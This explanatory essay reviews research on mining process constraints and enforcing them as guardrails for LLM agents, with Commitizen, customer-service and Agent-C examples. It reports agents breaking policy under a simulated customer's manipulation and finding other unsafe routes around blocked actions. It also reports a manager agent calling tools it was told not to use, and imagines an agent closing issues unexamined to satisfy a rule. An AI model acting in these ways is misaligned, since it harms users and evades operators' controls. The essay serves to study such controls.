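A Declare miner can output "no refund before an identity check" as a candidate rule, but someone still has to decide whether agents must follow it. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (Bala, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, PM4AA, that largely automates this decision. PM4AA mines the history of a software project and turns the results into working agents, with the mined constraints as guardrails. The paper applies it to Commitizen, an open-source tool that helps programmers describe their code changes in a standard format.

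### From project history to agents

The pipeline has six steps:

1. A program extracts the project's history from GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The log links each event to the users, commits (saved code changes) and issues (bug reports, requests and questions) involved.
2. A second program labels each commit by the prefix of its message, such as "feat" for a new feature or "docs" for documentation.
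3. A set of fixed criteria gives each user one role.
4. The pipeline splits the log by role.
5. For each role, mining programs produce a chart of which activities follow which, a flowchart and, where possible, a list of Declare constraints. A language model adds a written description of the role.
6. IBM's coding assistant, BOB, reads all of this and writes the agents' code.

The Commitizen log runs from November 2017 to November 2025 and contains 21,488 events, 1,459 issues, 2,765 commits and 589 user accounts. About 62% of the commits had a message that the program could label. The users fall into eight roles, four of which share a row here:

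| Role | Who gets it | Users | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | automated accounts | 6 | 3,394 |
| Issue reporter | people who never commit code | 425 | 16,037 |
| Maintainer | people with at least 20 commits of at least three kinds | 8 | 2,149 |
| Quality engineer, technical writer, feature developer, DevOps engineer | people who mostly do one kind of work | 84 | 380 |
| Contributor | everyone else | 66 | 236 |

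The events add up to more than 21,488 because one event can involve users with different roles.

Bala and colleagues treated each issue as a case and mined constraints with *Declare4Py* (Donadello, Riva and colleagues, 2022), a library that builds candidate rules from single activities and pairs of activities. They kept rules with a support of at least 0.5, which in this library means that at least half of the traces satisfy the rule. They also set a "maximum constraint cardinality of two" without explaining it. This setting probably limits rules about how often an activity occurs to counts of at most two.

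Only the bots and the issue reporters had informative constraints, because the logs of the other six roles each contained a single type of activity. The maintainers, who presumably know the project's rules best, therefore contributed none. The reporters' log includes reviews and merges (adding a change to the main code), which is odd for people who never commit code. Either the log lists some people twice, once as a commit author and once as a GitHub user, or it includes merges that somebody else made on a reporter's issue. In both cases, an agent modelled on this log could take on work that belongs to maintainers.

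BOB turned the eight roles into five agents, one of which combines the feature developer, contributor, maintainer and DevOps engineer. According to Bala and colleagues, the constraints supplied "policy checks and approval gating".

### What the tests covered

Bala and colleagues ran three smoke tests, quick checks that software works at all. A request for a fuller project description went to the technical writing agent, which planned a documentation task. A request for a function that prints "hello world" went to the implementation agent, which planned the code and a review. A report of crashes with large files went to the bot agent, which planned to label the issue and assign a reviewer.

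The researchers count all three routes as correct but don't present them as evidence of general effectiveness. The third could be disputed, since the researchers also make the implementation agent responsible for bug fixes. They did not test whether an agent would follow a mined constraint.

In a separate study, ten Master's students, PhD students and teaching assistants at one university read the specifications of four agents. They rated five statements about each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

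| Statement | Median |
|---|---|
| The agent's tasks are clear | 4 |
| The information the agent needs is clear | 4 |
| Working with the agent would take little effort | 4 |
| I could trace and debug the agent's mistakes | 3 |
| It is clear when the agent may act alone and when it must wait for a person | 2 |

The third result is hard to interpret because Bala and colleagues write that they worded that statement negatively to catch careless answers, but the printed version is worded positively.

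The technical writing agent scored only 1.5 for the last statement, apparently because participants couldn't tell whether it would publish its changes or only draft them. The log may not contain the answer, because it can record that somebody published a change but not whether that person needed permission. Declare's templates can express what must or must not happen, but not what an agent may do without asking.

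The participants never used the agents. Bala and colleagues acknowledge that a specification can be easy to understand and still lead to bad behaviour.

### How a common outcome becomes a duty

Bala and colleagues describe the mined constraints as "normative boundaries" for the agents. A threshold of 0.5 is far too low for a normative boundary, because a rule can pass even if half of the cases break it.

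In the invented log of 1,000 customer-service runs, 500 contain an identity check, so the rule "every run contains an identity check" would pass the threshold. An agent with that guardrail would have to check the identity of a customer who only wanted to know when a parcel would arrive. If the search for frequent pairs used the same threshold, it would drop the refund rule from the list.

The only constraint Bala and colleagues print is that the activity "closed" occurs at least once. Since each issue is a case, this means somebody closes the issue at some point. If the miner had used all 1,459 issues, 730 closed ones would have been enough for the rule to pass.

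This constraint plausibly describes the project, but it could do real damage as an instruction to an agent. People close issues because they have fixed a bug, found a duplicate, rejected a request, or stopped hearing from the reporter. The constraint doesn't distinguish between these reasons or specify who should decide. An agent could satisfy it by closing every new issue immediately, even though some valid bugs should stay open for months. An issue that somebody closed by mistake and then reopened also satisfies the constraint, although it is still open.

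The issue reporter agent's specification includes the sensible instruction not to "close issues without strong resolution evidence". But this can't have come from the mined constraints alone, because no Declare template expresses how strong the evidence is. The language models that produced the specification probably added it from general knowledge. A reader can't tell which instructions reflect the project's history and which a model made up.

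### Draft rules for people to review

There is still a good case for mining a project's history, because much of how people work together is unwritten and newcomers learn it by watching. Agents with standard roles such as "programmer" and "tester" would miss these local practices. In Di Ciccio and Mecella's email test, most of the mined constraints were right, and some surprised even the colleague whose work they described.

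A maintainer who was asked "Does every issue have to be closed eventually?" could answer quickly, perhaps with "Only if we've fixed it, or if the reporter hasn't replied for a month". That is a much better rule than the mined one, and the maintainer might never have thought to write it down without being asked.

A threshold of 0.5 is reasonable for drafting questions, because people often break real norms and a reviewer can reject the rules that only describe habits. The same threshold is unsafe if the rules go straight into an agent. PM4AA has no step in which maintainers approve the constraints before BOB uses them, although adding one would take little work.

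Reviewers also need an accurate translation of each rule. The framework in *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* translates its constraints into plain sentences. One constraint requires an invoice after every goods receipt and a goods receipt before every invoice, but the sentence printed next to it puts the goods receipt after the invoice. A manager who approved that sentence would be approving the opposite order from the one the software checks.

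### Comparing the log with written instructions

An agent usually has written instructions, which can help justify or reject a rule. Fournier and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PM4AA, use them to separate intended from accidental variation. Wherever runs split into different paths, a language model searches the instructions for a statement that calls for the choice. If it finds one, the variation is treated as intended. Otherwise, the variation may come from the randomness of the agent's model, and the developer should look into it.

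With this approach, a rule gets its authority from the document, so it can still be valid even if most runs break it. In most runs of the calculator test, for example, the manager agent did sums that it had been instructed to delegate.

The manager kept calling tools even after the researchers gave it an explicitly empty tool list. It stopped only after they also tightened the wording of the task and of the manager's role.

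The evidence comes from one application and one sum. The researchers checked only one split against the instructions, and 122 of the 290 runs reached it. They calculate that at least 299 runs would have to reach it for a 95% chance of seeing a path that 1% of runs take. They also don't measure how often the language model finds the right instruction.

Instructions also have gaps. If Commitizen's guidelines don't mention closing issues, the mined rule could be a coincidence or a norm so obvious that nobody wrote it down. Comparing the rule with the guidelines can reveal the gap, but a person has to decide which explanation is right.

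### Borrowing rules from reference models

A reference process model is a flowchart of how a common kind of work, such as purchasing, should run. The framework in *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models* extracts rules that hold in every run such a model allows. It matches these rules to the activities in a log by meaning, so a rule about checking an order can apply to an activity called "examine purchase order". It ranks the matches, lets users remove rules that don't interest them, and resolves contradictions before checking the log. Because the rules come from outside the log, a habit recorded in it can't become a rule.

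Its developers had no public collection of reference models for their main test, so they used 1,500 models by academic users of a modelling tool and assumed that these represented best practice. They extracted rules from four-fifths of the models, then generated logs from the rest and added errors to them. They repeated this until every model had served as a test case.

In an average log, the framework with its preferred settings found 81% of the violations, and 50% of its alerts were correct. When the alerts from all logs are counted together, only about 31% were correct, because some logs produced very many false alarms. The framework worked best on standard processes. In one order-handling log, its rules about pairs of activities found all 246 violations without a false alarm. For a process that calculates compensation during parental leave, rules of this kind found 56% of the violations,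 and only 30% of their alerts were correct.

The developers also tried a private collection of about 4,000 reference models on real logs. In a purchasing log, 10,722 of 15,182 cases (71%) broke the rule that somebody should confirm an invoice after creating it. A miner with a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected this rule. The rule may still be wrong for this company, which may confirm invoices outside the system or not need to confirm them at all. For a sales log, the developers asked a specialist in process operations, who agreed that violations of four of the rules showed a lack of discipline. This is better evidence than the purchasing result because it combines an outside standard with the judgement of somebody who knows the work.

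Taking rules from a reference model wouldn't necessarily solve the Commitizen problem. A reference model for handling issues could easily end with "close issue", which would give the agent the same duty.

### Keeping the rules that improve results

Another way to justify a rule is to add it to the agent's prompt and see whether the agent does better. Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth did this in *COMPASS* with an agent that answers questions about semiconductor companies by writing database queries. They tested each prompt with 690 runs, asking 69 questions ten times each.

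The agent more often wrote a query straight after a search, without first examining the results, in runs it judged unsuccessful (14% compared with 9%). After Dorsch and colleagues added to the prompt a list of allowed and restricted steps and the agent's limit of ten cycles per question, these premature queries fell from 10% to 5%. Another prompt told the agent to alternate between exploring the data and writing queries.

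They measured the answers with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a query returns most of the correct results and few wrong ones. Harder questions require the agent to follow more links in the data:

| Links to follow | Original prompt | Restricted steps | Alternating phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Two | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Three | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
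| Four | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

With both new prompts, the agent did better on the first three kinds of question but worse on the hardest kind. Dorsch and colleagues suggest that the fixed steps made the agent more reliable but also more rigid. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because they used the same 69 questions to find the patterns and to test the new prompts.

This is a good way to choose a search strategy, whose only purpose is to find the answer. But an identity check can prevent a refund and never helps one go through, so this is a poor way to decide whether an agent should run one.

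### What Agent-C guarantees

Once an operator has chosen a rule, software can stop the agent from breaking it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program called Agent-C that does this. Before a tool call runs, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run and uses a logic solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If no continuation could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again.

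The rules can refer to a call's arguments and results, and to the contents of the database. For example, one rule lets the agent look up an order only after it has successfully looked up the identity of the customer who owns that order. This would stop an agent from identifying Ana and then opening Ben's order, which an ordinary precedence rule would allow.

Kamath and colleagues prove two guarantees. If a run has complied so far, any tool call that Agent-C allows keeps it compliant, and any run that ends normally has satisfied every rule. The guarantees are strongest for rules such as "no refund before an identity check", because Agent-C can block the refund. It can't force the model to take a later step that a rule requires. If the model stops too early, Agent-C ends the run with an error, and the second guarantee doesn't apply. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes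 the database in the meantime.

They tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of Yao and colleagues' benchmark, using two models that newer ones have since overtaken:

| Model and tasks | Followed the policy, without Agent-C | Followed it and completed the task, without Agent-C | Followed it and completed the task, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 77% | 80% |
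| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 38% | 43% |

With Agent-C, both models followed the policy in 100% of runs, which was nearly guaranteed because Agent-C enforces the policy that the score measures. The agents also completed slightly more tasks than without it, a more informative result because it shows that the restrictions didn't hinder them. In 17 other retail tasks, where the simulated customer tried to get the agent to break the policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the intended harm in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

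Blocking unsafe actions doesn't always lead agents to complete tasks safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study on the same benchmark in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The operator's rules have to cover those routes too.

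The rules also have to mean what the operator intended. Kamath and colleagues wrote their rules by hand from the benchmark's policy documents, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another set from the same text. With a small model on the retail tasks, the two sets gave the same scores, although the generated rules contained some unnecessary checks. Dantas and colleagues, however, cite a benchmark for translating plain language into a formal planning language, where only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning. They rate the certainty of the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very low.

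Agent-C enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. Its rule language can express "this call happens at least once", so an operator could enter the mined Commitizen constraint to require the agent to close every issue. Suppose a user reports a crash without giving their version number, and the agent asks for it. By Agent-C's formal definition, the run ends with an error and the user never receives the question, because the agent hasn't closed the issue. If the agent instead closes the issue without investigating and thanks the user for the report, the run complies with the rule and ends normally.
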